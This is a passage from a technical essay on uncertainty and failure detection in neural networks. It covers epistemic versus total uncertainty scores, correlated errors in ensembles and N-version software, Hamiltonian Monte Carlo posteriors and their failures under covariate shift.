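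The correlation of 0.96 is compatible with the example in which risk and regret led to opposite decisions, because how much the two differ depends on the networks and the data. On CIFAR-10H, regret made up 69% of the risk under log loss, and the two put the images in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.99), so a score that was good for one was good for the other. When Paplhám and colleagues trained networks on the full spread of people's answers in the other image datasets, regret fell from 59% of the risk to 37%, and its correlation with risk fell from 0.95 to 0.76. On one set of tree photographs, the two method rankings then correlated at only 0.25. The difference between risk and regret therefore matters more as a network gets closer to the best possible predictor, because extra knowledge would not prevent most of its remaining errors.

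A more direct test compares two scores from the same method, so the predictions and their errors stay fixed. The table shows normalised AURC for errors and the equivalent measure for regret, both under right-or-wrong loss (lower is better).

| Method | Errors, epistemic score | Errors, total score | Regret, epistemic score | Regret, total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.616 | 0.275 | 0.347 | 0.066 |
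| Dropout, rate 0.1 | 0.922 | 0.336 | 0.868 | 0.100 |
| Laplace, last layer | 0.981 | 0.315 | 0.969 | 0.103 |
| SWAG | 0.291 | 0.194 | 0.173 | 0.113 |
| DDU | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.089 | 0.089 |

The total score detected errors better than the epistemic score for 12 of the 14 methods and tied for the other two. It was also better at finding regret, the epistemic score's own target. Some of these gaps are extreme because, under right-or-wrong loss, the epistemic score is zero whenever all members prefer the same class, which probably leaves most images tied. Mutual information doesn't have this problem, and with log loss as the measure of risk, the deep ensemble's gap shrinks to 0.495 against 0.461, still in the total score's favor.

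The ranking of methods is less useful for choosing which one to use, because normalised AURC does not penalise a method for making more errors. The three methods with the best normalised scores for detecting errors were also the three least accurate, at 89% to 90%, compared with 96% for the deep ensemble.

### When the source of the uncertainty matters

Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the source of uncertainty may not matter to an agent that must make a prediction. The case for epistemic scores is strongest when the agent has other options, such as asking an expert or collecting more data.

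Chow's rule counts only the errors among accepted inputs. If an expert classifies the rejected inputs, the expert's errors count too, and referring an input reduces the expected number of errors by the network's chance of error on that input minus the expert's. Suppose the clinic can refer 1,000 of the 2,000 images from the earlier example.

| The expert's ability | Total errors if the ambiguous images go to the expert | Total errors if the unfamiliar images go |
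|---|---|---|
| As good as the best possible predictor | 500 | 400 |
| Always right, for example after a sharper scan | 100 | 400 |

In the first row, the expert sees the same ambiguous images and also gets 40% of them wrong, so referring them gains nothing. The gain from a referral then equals the regret, and a perfect epistemic score is the best one to use. If the expert can get new information, total uncertainty is better. The two scores do equally well when the expert gets 30% of the ambiguous images wrong. A developer can estimate this error rate by having experts label a sample of rejected inputs. Paplhám and colleagues did not test referral to people, so we don't yet know whether current epistemic scores are accurate enough to deliver this gain.

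The argument about data collection is that labels for ambiguous inputs teach a network little, so a developer should label inputs with high epistemic uncertainty. Paplhám and colleagues tested this using the true regret, which is more accurate than any estimate of it. On most of their datasets, they started with 500 labelled images, added the 500 with the highest regret in each of eight rounds, and retrained the network each time. With one label per image, this did worse than choosing images at random in every run on six of seven real datasets. Ordinary scores from the same network, such as entropy, beat the true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons. The true regret did beat random choice on the face dataset.

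Regret measures how wrong the current network is on one input, whereas the value of a label depends on how much it improves the retrained network on all inputs. A strange image may have high regret, but labeling it may help little if the network never sees anything similar. Estimated epistemic scores can still be useful for choosing which inputs to label. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that selecting training data by mutual information worked better than selecting it by entropy, and suggests that mutual information tracks how much information the next label will provide about the model's parameters. On CIFAR-10, Paplhám and colleagues got mixed results under log loss. Selecting by the total score gave better data for seven methods and selecting by the epistemic score did so for four, with two ties. An epistemic score is worth trying for data collection, but success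 there is little evidence that the score will catch errors.

The remaining defence is that deployment brings inputs that training lacked. If some of them belong to new classes, the network is bound to get those wrong, and Chow's rule has to take this into account. Let $w(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ belongs to a new class, and $e(x)$ the chance of error if it doesn't. The total chance of error is

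$$w(x) + (1 - w(x))\,e(x)$$

and $w(x)$ depends on the density ratio and on how common new classes are. Take an unfamiliar image of a kind that is nine times as frequent among new classes as among known ones, with $e = 0.1$. If 1% of all inputs belong to new classes, $w$ is 0.08 and the chance of error is 17.5%, so the detector should still reject an ambiguous image with a 40% chance first. If 20% do, the chance of error rises to 72% and the order reverses. An outlier score can therefore improve an error detector, but as an addition to the ordinary chance of error, with a weight that depends on where the system will run.

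The developer rarely knows what new inputs will look like. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an extra class for "anything else" that contained cups and skyscrapers. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to the porcupines it was trained on.

Ensembles and Bayesian approximations don't need examples of outliers, and they can help detect errors even when the epistemic part isn't used on its own. If the members disagree about an unfamiliar input, averaging them lowers the maximum probability and so raises the total uncertainty score, as in the earlier Laplace example with two features. Subtracting the aleatoric part would add no information about unfamiliar inputs and would make the score miss ambiguous ones. On some errors, though, all the members give the same wrong answer, and averaging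 doesn't raise the score.

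## How often do the members of an ensemble agree on a wrong answer?

Safety engineers used disagreement to detect failures long before deep learning. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps from different microprocessors, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by more than a set threshold. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes this system and similar ones on railways and in reactor designs. The members of a deep ensemble can also work as redundant channels. If one member makes an error alone, the others disagree with it, but if several members make an error together (a common-mode error), they may not disagree.

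### Why separate training does not give independent errors

If two networks each had a 5% error rate and failed independently, they would both be wrong on 0.25% of inputs. Software engineers hoped for this kind of gain from N-version programming, in which several teams write programs to the same specification and the system uses the majority output. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why this hope is usually false even if the teams never speak to each other, and their argument also applies to networks.

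Let $q(x)$ be the probability that a network misclassifies input $x$ when a developer trains it from a random start. (For Eckhardt and Lee, it was the share of programmers whose program would fail on $x$.) Two ensemble members have separate random starts, so on any fixed input their failures are independent, and both fail with probability $q(x)^2$. The average over all the inputs that the system receives is

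$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[q^2] = (\mathbb{E}[q])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(q)$$

The first term on the right is the rate at which two members would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance can't be negative, so the actual rate is at least that high. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, one member's failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes the other member more likely to fail.

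Suppose 95% of inputs are easy, with $q = 0.01$, and 5% are hard, with $q = 0.81$. A single member's error rate is $0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.81 = 5\%$. The rate at which two members are both wrong is $0.95 \times 0.01^2 + 0.05 \times 0.81^2 = 3.3\%$, about 13 times the rate under independence. If one member is wrong, the other is also wrong 66% of the time.

| | If errors were independent | With the hard inputs |
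|---|---|---|
| Two members, both wrong | 0.25% | 3.3% |
| Five members, all wrong | 0.00003% | 1.7% |
| Three members, majority wrong | 0.7% | 4.6% |
| Five members, majority wrong | 0.12% | 4.7% |

A majority vote barely improves on a single member here, and five members do slightly worse than three. Most members are wrong on the hard inputs, so adding members makes a wrong majority more likely on those inputs. The vote's error rate approaches 5% as the ensemble grows. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in one of their examples, where reliability peaked at seven versions.

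They had no measurements of $q$, so they assumed values. In one example, the average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input caused more than a tenth of the programs to fail. A majority vote among five versions reduced the failure rate by about two orders of magnitude, whereas it would have been more than five orders of magnitude if the programs had failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion required seventeen versions, compared with five under independence.

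The theorem is about averages over many pairs of members. One particular pair might fail on entirely different inputs by luck. It also assumes that both members come from the same training procedure. With two different procedures, which have failure probabilities $q_A(x)$ and $q_B(x)$, the variance becomes a covariance:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[q_A]\,\mathbb{E}[q_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(q_A, q_B)$$

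If inputs that are hard for one procedure tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and joint failures can be rarer than if the networks failed independently. This is the theoretical reason for building an ensemble from different kinds of networks.

### Joint failures that still raise an alarm

Two ensemble members can both be wrong and still disagree. If one labels a cat as a dog and the other labels it as a frog, comparing their answers reveals the problem. The comparison misses it only when both give the same wrong label. Eckhardt and Lee distinguished between identical and dissimilar wrong outputs but counted both as failures, because a flight control system may have no safe state to fall back on. A failure detector that can pass the input to a person only needs the members to disagree, even if neither is right.

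In the example, the rate of shared wrong labels depends on how the errors are spread over the classes. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so the rate is the full 3.3%. With ten classes and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, two wrong members give the same label a ninth of the time, and the rate falls to 0.37%. Real classifiers are probably closer to the two-class case, since an unclear picture of a cat is much more likely to look like a dog than like a truck.

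An error that all the members share can sometimes still be detected. If every member assigns a probability of only 0.55 to the same wrong class, their average is also 0.55, and a detector based on the maximum softmax probability can reject the prediction. A shared error goes undetected by every score only when all the members are confident in the wrong class.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

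Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption. They gave students at two American universities the specification of a small anti-missile program, which had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and wrote 27 programs. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran it on a million more and checked its outputs against those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

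Six of the programs never failed, and even the least reliable was correct on 99% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, more than one would have failed on about 126 tests. In fact, more than one failed on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and eight failed together on two of those tests.

Even so, in 80% of the 18,962 individual program failures, no other program failed on the same test. Comparing the programs' outputs would have exposed all of these failures. It would also have exposed some of the rest, because Knight and Leveson counted a program as failing if any of its 241 output values was wrong, so two programs could fail the same test with different outputs. So although the experiment shows that the programs' failures were not independent, it does not give the rate of undetected errors.

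Programmers can make the same mistake without sharing any code. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. This made their programs fail between 71 and 206 times each, but on the same test only eight times. Others overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a line. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, always on tests that the first had also failed. Programs with the same fault can fail on different tests because the rest of the program affects when the fault matters.

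In the Knight and Leveson experiment, about half of the faults involved two or more programs. Programs from different universities still shared faults, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of the common ones. The experiment covered only one problem, and the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long. Proponents of N-version programming also criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

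Language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper, and people have started to experiment with N-version programming again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). If all the versions are independent samples from one language model with the same prompt, Eckhardt and Lee's theorem applies. $q$ is high wherever the model usually misreads the specification, and generating more versions doesn't lower it.

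### Error overlap between neural networks

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, measured how much the errors of ImageNet classifiers overlap. They paired a ResNet-50 (76.5% accuracy) with networks that differed from it to varying degrees but had similar accuracy (74% to 78%). For each pair, they counted the images that exactly one network classified correctly.

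These counts are enough to calculate how often both networks were wrong. If their error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$ and exactly one is right on a share $d$ of the images, both are wrong on a share $(e_1 + e_2 - d)/2$. The last two columns below come from this formula.

| Second network | Main difference from the ResNet-50 | Exactly one right | Both wrong | ResNet-50's errors that the second network gets right |
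|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, retrained | Random start | 8.5% | 19.4% | 17% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Architecture | 11.4% | 17.6% | 25% |
| ViT-B/16 | Architecture | 14.7% | 17.1% | 27% |
| SimCLR | Training objective | 12.8% | 17.6% | 25% |
| CLIP-S | Objective and data | 16.9% | 15.5% | 34% |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | Objective and data | 23.0% | 12.5% | 47% |

Independent errors would put the "both wrong" column between 5% and 6% for every pair. The retrained copy, which is what a deep ensemble normally consists of, is far above that. When the original ResNet-50 is wrong, the copy is also wrong 83% of the time. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the variance of $q$ is about 0.14. The largest possible value at this accuracy is 0.18, which would mean that each image defeats either every copy or none. (An appendix figure in the paper gives a lower count of images that both copies got wrong, 7,154,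 or about 14% of the 50,000 in the ImageNet validation set. That count doesn't fit the reported accuracies.)

Ensemble members share slightly fewer errors when they differ in architecture, or in training objective on the same images. Shared errors fall most when one member is a network like CLIP or ALIGN, which was trained on a separately collected set of images with text and with a different objective. CLIP-S was better at classifying images of human-made objects, and a ResNet-50 was better at images of nature. When only one of these two networks was right, it tended to be the more confident, so averaging their probabilities often gave the right answer. Two copies of the ResNet-50 did not show this pattern.

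The last column gives a lower bound on the share of errors that a failure detector would catch by comparing the networks' labels. The true share may be higher because the detector would also catch cases where the networks choose different wrong labels, which Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues did not count. Comparison with a retrained copy catches at least 17% of the ResNet-50's errors and wrongly flags about 6% of its correct predictions. Comparison with ALIGN catches at least 47% and wrongly flags about 16%. Because the false-alarm rates differ, these figures alone do not show that ALIGN is the better detector at a fixed false-alarm rate.

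Some of the overlap would remain however different the networks were, because ImageNet's ambiguous pictures raise $q$ for every training method.

### Does disagreement add anything when the data shift?

Deep ensembles owe much of their reputation to tests on shifted data, the best known of which is a 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues. Later papers summarise it as finding that ensembles were less overconfident than the other methods on shifted inputs and stayed well calibrated on both familiar and unfamiliar data. A popular explanation was that the training data constrain the members less on unfamiliar inputs, so they disagree more there.

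Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this explanation with ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. They measured the uncertainty of a probability vector by $U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which is zero for a certain prediction. For this measure, the uncertainty of the averaged prediction splits exactly into two parts:

$$U(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m U(p_m)}_{\text{average member}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \lVert p_m - \bar p\rVert^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

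The members disagreed more on shifted images. But each member was also less certain on them, and uncertain members tend to disagree on familiar images too. Abe and colleagues therefore compared familiar and shifted images on which the average member was equally uncertain. The expected disagreement was nearly identical for the two groups, with differences of a few percent at most or too small to be statistically significant.

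So on these datasets, disagreement gives little information about the shift beyond the members' own uncertainty. The shifted images all belonged to classes the networks were trained on. The test also did not compare errors with correct predictions, so it does not show whether disagreement helps to find errors among equally uncertain predictions.

Disagreement measures exactly how much lower the ensemble's Brier score is than the average of its members' scores. The Brier score is the squared distance between a probability vector and the true label. For example, if two members output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), their disagreement is 0.045, so the ensemble's Brier score is 0.045 lower than their average.

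| True class | Average Brier score of the members | Brier score of the ensemble | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.045 |
| Second | 1.170 | 1.125 | 0.045 |

Disagreement measures how much averaging the members' predictions improves the probabilities on an input. This improvement is the same whether the ensemble is right or wrong, and an error the members share can be much larger than it.

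A larger network can produce much the same improvement as an ensemble. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four 18-layer residual networks with a single wider network that had the same Brier score, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer set of similar images. The ensemble and the wider network mostly improved predictions on the same images. Their per-image gains over one small network had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the newer one.

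Diversity also did not make the ensembles more robust to shifted images. For single networks, accuracy on familiar images closely predicts accuracy on shifted ones, and the ensembles followed the same trend rather than exceeding it. Abe and colleagues also found this for calibration and the Brier score, and for ensembles that mixed architectures.

This is compatible with the large gains that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues got from mixed pairs. A mixed ensemble can be more accurate on familiar images and therefore more accurate on shifted ones. Abe and colleagues found no protection against shift beyond that of an equally accurate single network.

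### Shared bias and lost disagreement

The members of an ensemble share the same architecture, training data and regularisation, so they can all be wrong in the same way. To separate these shared errors from disagreement, *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2026) splits the expected loss of a trained network into noise in the data, bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the truth and the average prediction over all possible training runs and datasets, and variance is how much single networks scatter around that average. Both are epistemic because more data or a better model could reduce them, but disagreement between members can only measure variance.

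Jiménez and colleagues showed that ensemble members can agree on a wrong answer in a one-dimensional regression task. The true curve oscillates quickly with almost no noise on the left side of the input range, and is smooth but noisy on the right. They trained a deep ensemble whose members each predict a mean and a noise variance. On the left, regularisation kept the networks from following the oscillations, so they made similar errors. The ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty there was low, and its estimate of the noise was far too high.

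The noise estimate absorbs the bias because training fits each network's variance to the squared distances between its predictions and the training labels. If the true noise variance is 0.01 and every member predicts 0.5 too high, the best-fitting variance is $0.5^2 + 0.01 = 0.26$. The members agree exactly, so the decomposition attributes the whole 0.26 to noise.

An error detector that uses total uncertainty could still flag this input, since the total is the right size even though it is attributed to the wrong source. But this requires the networks to learn from errors on training data near the input. They have no such errors if they fit their training labels perfectly, or if the bias appears only in inputs from a new hospital.

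Disagreement also misses the variance that comes from the choice of training data, since the members share one dataset. To measure it, Jiménez and colleagues trained networks on 20 simulated datasets with 10 random seeds each, and found that an ordinary ensemble of ten underestimated the full spread. Using real data, Jain and Bates estimated that for every unit of disagreement from the seeds, varying the training data added about 0.21 units on CIFAR-10, 0.50 on ImageNet, 0.42 on news articles and 0.55 on a small set of skin images. Their theory leaves out shared bias because it assumes that the model can represent the truth.

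Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic scores as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty, and checking for bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge. A high score is then still informative, but a low score can mean that the members agree on either the right answer or the same wrong one.

Larger networks may produce low scores more often. Jiménez and colleagues cite 2024 work by Fellaji and Pennerath on Bayesian neural networks, in which epistemic uncertainty could collapse as the model grew. One would expect the opposite, because a model with more parameters has more ways to fit the same data.

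Greater accuracy can also make members more likely to share their remaining errors. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in software reliability, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. In the earlier example, suppose better training removes every error on the easy inputs and none on the hard ones. Each member's error rate falls from 5% to 4.05%. But when one member is wrong, the other is now also wrong 81% of the time instead of 66%, so disagreement exposes a smaller share of the errors.

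### What ensembles still buy

Ensembling still reliably improves a classifier. In the ImageNet experiments, averaging the ResNet-50 with its retrained copy gave an accuracy of 77.3%, almost one percentage point higher than the original alone, and averaging it with ALIGN gave 83.4%. The gain with ALIGN came from adding a network trained on a much larger dataset. Adding a weaker network can also help. EfficientNet-B3 had an accuracy of 80.9% alone and 84.9% when averaged with ALIGN, which had an accuracy of only 75.5% by itself.

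Abe and colleagues also recommend ensembles as a reliable "black box" improvement on both familiar and shifted data. A developer with a working training script only has to rerun it, while finding a larger single network that performs as well can take more effort. The researchers found no other reason to prefer an ensemble to an equally accurate single network, and they warn against relying on the ensemble's diversity to measure uncertainty when true labels are unavailable.

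A developer who wants to use disagreement as an alarm can test it on labelled data by counting the errors on which all members confidently choose the same wrong label. This number can't be worked out from the ensemble's error rate alone. In the example with hard inputs and two classes, all five members would misclassify about 17 of 1,000 test inputs, which is enough for a rough estimate. For very rare failures, no feasible test is large enough. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the failure rates that life-critical software requires.

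If the members often agree on a wrong answer, retraining the same network with more seeds will mostly reproduce the shared errors. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers create diversity deliberately, by looking for ways redundant parts could fail together and changing the design to remove them. For an ensemble, the evidence from ImageNet suggests starting with members trained on different data.

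## Does more exact Bayesian inference improve failure detection?

A Bayesian might argue that ensemble members share errors because five training runs cover little of the posterior over the weights. Dropout and Laplace also approximate the posterior crudely. If these methods' scores miss errors because of the approximations, a method that approximates the posterior more closely should catch more of them.

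The earlier logistic model has only one weight, so we can check it by integrating its posterior numerically. The table shows the model's probability for the first class.

| $x$ | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.880 | 0.982 | above 0.99999 |
| With Laplace | 0.848 | 0.931 | 0.967 |
| Exact posterior | 0.877 | 0.962 | 0.996 |

The exact posterior is skewed, with a peak at a weight of 1.99 and a mean of 2.31, because the ten labels are stronger evidence against small weights than against large ones. The Laplace Gaussian is symmetric and puts too much probability on weights near zero, which lowers the model's confidence, and the probit formula lowers it slightly further. Most of the drop in confidence under Laplace was therefore approximation error, which exact inference removes. Exact inference keeps the inputs in the same order, so failure detection doesn't change.

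This check is impossible for a deep network, so the best substitute is to draw samples from its posterior.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) simulates a particle that rolls over the loss surface. The particle's position is the current set of weights $\theta$, and the height of the surface is the training loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, including weight decay. Each sample takes four steps:

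1. Give the particle a random push, which is a momentum $r$ with one standard normal number per weight.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on the whole training set, turn the momentum downhill accordingly, and move the weights a short distance along it.
3. Repeat the second step many times, so that the particle ends up far from where it started.
4. Compare the total energy $H = \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert r\rVert^2$ at the start and the end. Accept the new weights with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}}})$. Otherwise, keep the old weights and count them again.

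In the one-weight model, suppose the particle starts at $w=1$ with a momentum of 0.5 and makes two moves with a step size of 0.5. It passes 1.45 and arrives at 2.09 with a momentum of 1.25. The loss falls from 4.18 to 3.47 and the energy of motion rises from 0.13 to 0.78, so the total goes from 4.31 to 4.26 and the algorithm accepts the new position. A perfect simulation would keep the total constant. The fourth step corrects for the error from moving in finite steps.

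The algorithm uses only the difference in energy, so it never needs the posterior's normalising constant, which no one can compute. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) gives this as the reason such methods suit Bayesian posteriors, and adds that the gradient keeps HMC from wandering at random. If the simulation runs long enough, the samples follow the posterior whatever its shape, whereas Laplace produces a Gaussian however much computation it gets. *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (2023) notes that HMC is commonly called the "gold standard" for Bayesian networks.

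### What the reference posterior achieved

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) ran HMC on modern architectures, including a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10. Each small step requires a gradient over the full training set, as much computation as one epoch of ordinary training. Sampling the CIFAR-10 posterior took about 60 million epochs on 512 TPU chips, while most papers on Bayesian networks use at most 5,000. This is too much computation for a deployed classifier, but the samples provide a reference for judging faster methods.

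On familiar test images, the average prediction of the HMC samples was more than five percentage points more accurate than a single trained network. It also beat deep ensembles in accuracy and in likelihood, the probability given to the true labels. It was slightly better than an ensemble at telling CIFAR-10 photographs from images in other datasets, although a detector based on Mahalanobis distance did better than both. None of the networks used data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images), because it doesn't fit easily into the Bayesian framework. Developers normally use it, so the baselines were weaker than they would be in practice.

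The result reversed on corrupted images. When the researchers pixelated the CIFAR-10 test images at the benchmark's highest severity, the Bayesian average classified 44% of them correctly, compared with 69% for the single trained network.

Of the methods that require less computation than HMC, stochastic-gradient HMC with a cyclical learning rate came closest to HMC's predictions. It estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples and repeatedly raises the learning rate so that the weights can leave one region and settle in another. Deep ensembles were about as close to HMC as a simpler mini-batch sampler and closer than mean-field variational inference, but their predictions still differed noticeably from HMC's.

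The reference samples came from several chains with different starting points, and the chains' predictions mostly agreed by a standard convergence test. But *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) examined the same samples and found that the chains' accuracy differed by up to 8% on some corruptions, far more than the variation within a chain. One of the three chains was less robust than the other two on every corruption tested. So the chains probably explored different regions of the posterior, and even 60 million epochs didn't cover all of it.

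### One dead pixel

The collapse on corrupted images is surprising because a posterior is supposed to be most useful where training data are lacking. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) traced much of the collapse to weights that the training data don't constrain.

Pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are black (zero) in every training example, so their weights have no effect on the likelihood. The posterior for these weights is therefore the same as the prior, and every posterior sample assigns them random values. In ordinary training, weight decay pulls these weights to zero instead, so the trained network ignores the pixels.

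The logistic model with a second feature that was always zero is an example of this. The random weight was useful there because it lowered the confidence on unfamiliar inputs without changing the predicted class. The class stayed the same because positive and negative values of the weight cancelled out in the average logit, which doesn't happen in a network with ReLU units.

Suppose a network has 100 hidden units, and the ordinary pixels of an image give each unit an activation of 1. The logit of the correct class is 6 minus four times the average activation, so it is 2, and the probability is 0.88. Then a dead pixel lights up with a value of 1. Its weight to each unit is drawn separately from a prior with a standard deviation of 1. The ReLU passes positive inputs but sets negative ones to zero, so this noise raises the average activation. If several dead pixels light up, the average rises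 further.

| Dead pixels lit | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation, over posterior samples | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.40 | 1.76 |
| Correct class, trained network | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Correct class, Bayesian average | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

With nine pixels lit, the Bayesian average gives the wrong class a probability of 72%. About nine in ten posterior samples choose that class despite having different random weights, so their disagreement is only a weak sign of the error. Because most samples share this error, drawing more would not remove it.

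Izmailov and colleagues prove that the result for black pixels also holds for any linear combination of inputs that is constant in the training data, for example when one feature always equals the sum of two others. Convolutional layers have the problem when such a combination is constant across all the small image patches they process. Added noise breaks these patterns, while shifting or rotating an image mostly preserves them. Consistent with this, the HMC networks in the MNIST experiments held up best on shifted, rotated, sheared and rescaled digits. With one of the priors, a convolutional network did no better than guessing on foggy or brightened digits, while a deep ensemble of ten networks stayed above 90% accuracy.

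Deep ensembles avoid the problem because weight decay sets their members' unused weights to zero too. Without weight decay, those weights would stay at their random initial values. SWAG and dropout also start from ordinary training. So these methods are more robust than HMC partly because they approximate the posterior badly.

Izmailov and colleagues kept HMC but changed the prior on the first layer's weights to one with covariance $\alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. This prior is narrow in any direction in which the inputs never vary. With this prior, HMC was competitive with deep ensembles under most shifts, although a single trained network still did better on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast.

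This remedy can also make failures harder to detect, because a network that ignores dead pixels can't become less certain when those pixels light up. That is the right behaviour if the lit pixels are only noise. But if they come from a kind of image that the network can't classify, the narrow prior has removed a signal that might have flagged the image.

### Cold posteriors

A year before the HMC study, *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) had reported trouble even on familiar data. Its researchers sampled from

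$$p_T(\theta \mid D) \propto e^{-\mathcal{L}(\theta)/T}$$

where the temperature $T=1$ gives the true posterior. They found that this posterior predicted systematically worse than a single network from ordinary training, and that temperatures far below 1 gave much better predictions. A temperature of 0.1 treats each example as if the network had seen it ten times, and tightens the prior by the same factor. In the one-weight model, it would cut the Laplace variance from 0.865 to 0.087. As $T$ approaches zero, all the samples gather around the weights with the lowest loss. If the true posterior predicts badly, the researchers asked, what is the use of approximating it more accurately?

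*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* found little sign of this effect and attributes it largely to data augmentation. With random crops and flips, the network trains on many versions of each image, but the loss still counts them as one observation, so the formula no longer describes a proper posterior. Another explanation is that benchmark labels contain few mistakes, because people selected and checked the images. A model whose prior implies noisier labels fits them too loosely, and cooling compensates for this. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) considers whether a prior that favours confident predictions could achieve the same result at $T=1$.

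These explanations can all be partly right, and in each the cause is something other than the sampling. Cooling also complicates failure detection, because it improves the predictions by removing the differences between samples that an epistemic score measures. At a temperature near zero, the predictions may be good, but the samples barely disagree on any input. The temperature that gives the best accuracy therefore need not give the best ranking of errors.

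Cooling the posterior doesn't fix the dead-pixel problem either. Izmailov and colleagues tried a temperature of 0.01, which improved results on some noisy images and worsened them on others, with little change on average.

### Unfamiliar inputs under an exact posterior

D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that the exact posterior is not necessarily good at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, although many papers test new approximations on such images as if it were. They use a model with only two hypotheses. Suppose the first gives class A a probability of 0.9 for every input, and the second gives it 0.1. After ten labels, nine of them A, the first hypothesis is $9^8$ times as likely as the second, or about 43 million times. Because the second hypothesis was the only alternative, exact inference now gives almost zero epistemic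 uncertainty everywhere, including on inputs unlike any in the training set.

Neural networks can represent many functions, but the prior determines how much those functions vary away from the data. To study this without approximation error, D'Angelo and Henning used networks with infinitely many hidden units. Such a network is equivalent to a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that allows exact inference in regression. The Gaussian process's kernel specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated.

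With the common RBF kernel, the correlation between outputs depends only on the distance between their inputs. Uncertainty is therefore equally high everywhere before training and falls only near training points, which is what an outlier detector needs. The kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network doesn't have this property, and its uncertainty poorly reflected where the training data was. HMC on ordinary finite networks gave similar results. In another test, two priors for the same network both fitted the data well but gave very different uncertainty outside it.

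They also trained an infinitely wide ReLU network on pairs of MNIST digits. The most uncertain test digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing. The scores therefore overlap, but these two extremes don't show how often the detector would fail.

A good prior may even make outlier detection worse. On data that follow a repeating wave, a prior that allows only periodic functions had a test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel, because it used the known structure. Its predictions were also confident far outside the training range, where they continued the wave. D'Angelo and Henning count this confidence as a drawback, which it is for an outlier detector. But a failure detector need not reject those predictions if the wave does continue.

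### Are closer approximations better?

If the exact posterior were the right target, methods closer to HMC should do better in practice. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) measured both closeness to HMC and practical performance. On CIFAR-10, they compared each method's probabilities with those of the HMC samples using total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. For example, the total variation between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) is 0.2.

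Ordinary training was the furthest from HMC, and last-layer Laplace was only slightly closer. SWAG, dropout and iVON, a newer form of variational inference, were closer than a deep ensemble. The closest were ensembles of iVON or SWAG networks. (The reference samples were those from the HMC study, and Seligmann and colleagues mention the doubts about their convergence.)

They then tested accuracy and calibration on six datasets from WILDS, a collection with realistic shifts such as camera traps in new locations. For convolutional networks, ensembles did much better on both than methods that cover a single region of weights. Building the ensembles from SWAG or dropout networks instead of ordinary ones helped only a little. So the deep ensemble did well on shifted images even though SWAG and dropout were closer to HMC. The two results come from different datasets, but together they give little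 support to the idea that closeness to the posterior makes predictions robust.

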